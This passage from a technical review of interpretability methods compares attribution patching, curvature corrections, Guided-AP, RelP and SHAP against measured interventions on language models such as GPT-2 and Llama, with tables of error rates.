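where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. They found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

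The second term needs only one additional backward pass, because Hδ can be computed without forming H. For larger changes, Zhang and Wang split the path from the old activation to the new one into several steps and apply the correction at each. To measure error, they average it over the five attention heads or other components with the largest true effects, then divide by the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model has to identify who received something, and the second prompt swaps the names. In the "facts" task, the second prompt replaces the original token with a random one.

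| Model and task | Attribution patching | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too slow |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too slow |
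| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | too slow |

The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error, because the change is too large for a second-order approximation. For facts, the error stays above 40% even with five steps. Adding up derivatives along the path should converge to the exact effect as the steps get smaller, but two different ways of doing so level off at almost the same error in Gemma-2-2B. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or part of the error comes from something other than curvature.

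The saturated-attention example shows why one step can fail. The second-order term adds only 0.017 to the predicted fall, bringing it to 0.020, while the true fall is 0.88. With five steps, the predicted fall is 0.95. Zhang and Wang consider earlier corrections too local, but here recalculating the attention weights, as Kramár and colleagues do, removes an error that the single second-order step does not remove.

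The size of the second-order term is still useful as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide it by the original estimate to get a reliability score, which would be about 5 in this example, far above their suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation.

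An alternative is to estimate attribution patching's errors from measurements. Guided-AP, the method in Zhang, Zheng and Wang's *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the median error to correct the rest. When there are many prompts for the same task, it instead estimates each component's recurring error. The method requires the model's departures from linearity to be similar from case to case, but they need not be small.

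*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses frozen coefficients. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation, and reports that the results match activation patching better. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the method as running the ordinary model forwards and a modified one backwards. The Swish example suggests why these coefficients can predict changes better than derivatives do. Patching usually involves large changes, and the frozen slope was exact for a change all the way to zero, although it was worse than the derivative for a small step. Its advantage should therefore depend on where the new activation lies; for the step from 2 to 1, the ordinary derivative was still closer.

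### Tests against interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, accept that gradient explanations can be useful but argue that ordinary training does not guarantee that they are reliable. A gradient measures sensitivity to tiny changes, while people usually want to know how the output would change if a word were absent. The two agree only if the model is nearly linear over the whole change, which ordinary training does not encourage. Madsen and colleagues add that a user may have no way of knowing whether the model is nearly linear there.

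This is an argument rather than a measurement. Its last step is too pessimistic for anyone who can run the model, because comparing a few predicted effects with measured ones, as Guided-AP does, shows how far to trust the gradient on that task. But the argument does raise a real problem with that comparison. If a model was never trained on inputs with missing words, its response to one may reflect how it handles unfamiliar inputs more than the missing word's role.

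Madsen and colleagues instead require an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated error, using only the kinds of intervention that appeared in the model's training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens, so an input with a masked word resembles its training inputs. They measure a word's importance by masking it rather than taking a gradient. Just before the output, the model expresses its hidden vector in terms of named concepts, so each logit is exactly a sum of concept contributions and a remainder. That sum correctly predicts the effect of changing a concept at this point because the final step is linear, as it is in other language models. The layers that compute the concepts from the text are still nonlinear.

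In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to express the activations of GPT-2 Small at layer 7 in terms of 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They explained the probes with gradient × input, integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features. To test the explanations, they intervened on GPT-2 itself, increasing each of 116 features and recording the change in how likely the model was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

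For a nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were much lower, at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × input. The 0.20 correlation was not statistically significant. None of the methods predicted whether a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful".

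These results suggest that agreement between methods does not confirm an explanation, but they are not evidence that gradients fail because language models are curved. The explanations describe the probe, whereas the interventions act on GPT-2. Even with a linear probe, where the gradient is the same everywhere and all three methods give identical scores, the correlation between scores and effect size was only 0.26. Most of the mismatch must therefore come from something other than a poor linear approximation, such as GPT-2 using the features differently from the probe.

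The linear probe also shows that the explanation has to match the intervention. Its raw weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects, while the attribution scores had a correlation of −0.05. The weight measures how sensitive the output is to increasing a feature by a set amount, which is what the intervention does. The attribution score multiplies the weight by the feature's departure from its average. Averaged over 2,000 reviews, these departures mostly cancel, so the sign of the resulting score depends largely on chance.

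Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features should matter. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, the attribution scores distinguished the features that had changed from the others with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word, the AUROC was 0.52. The relevant features are often inactive after a deletion, so a score based on what is present in the sentence gives little information about them.
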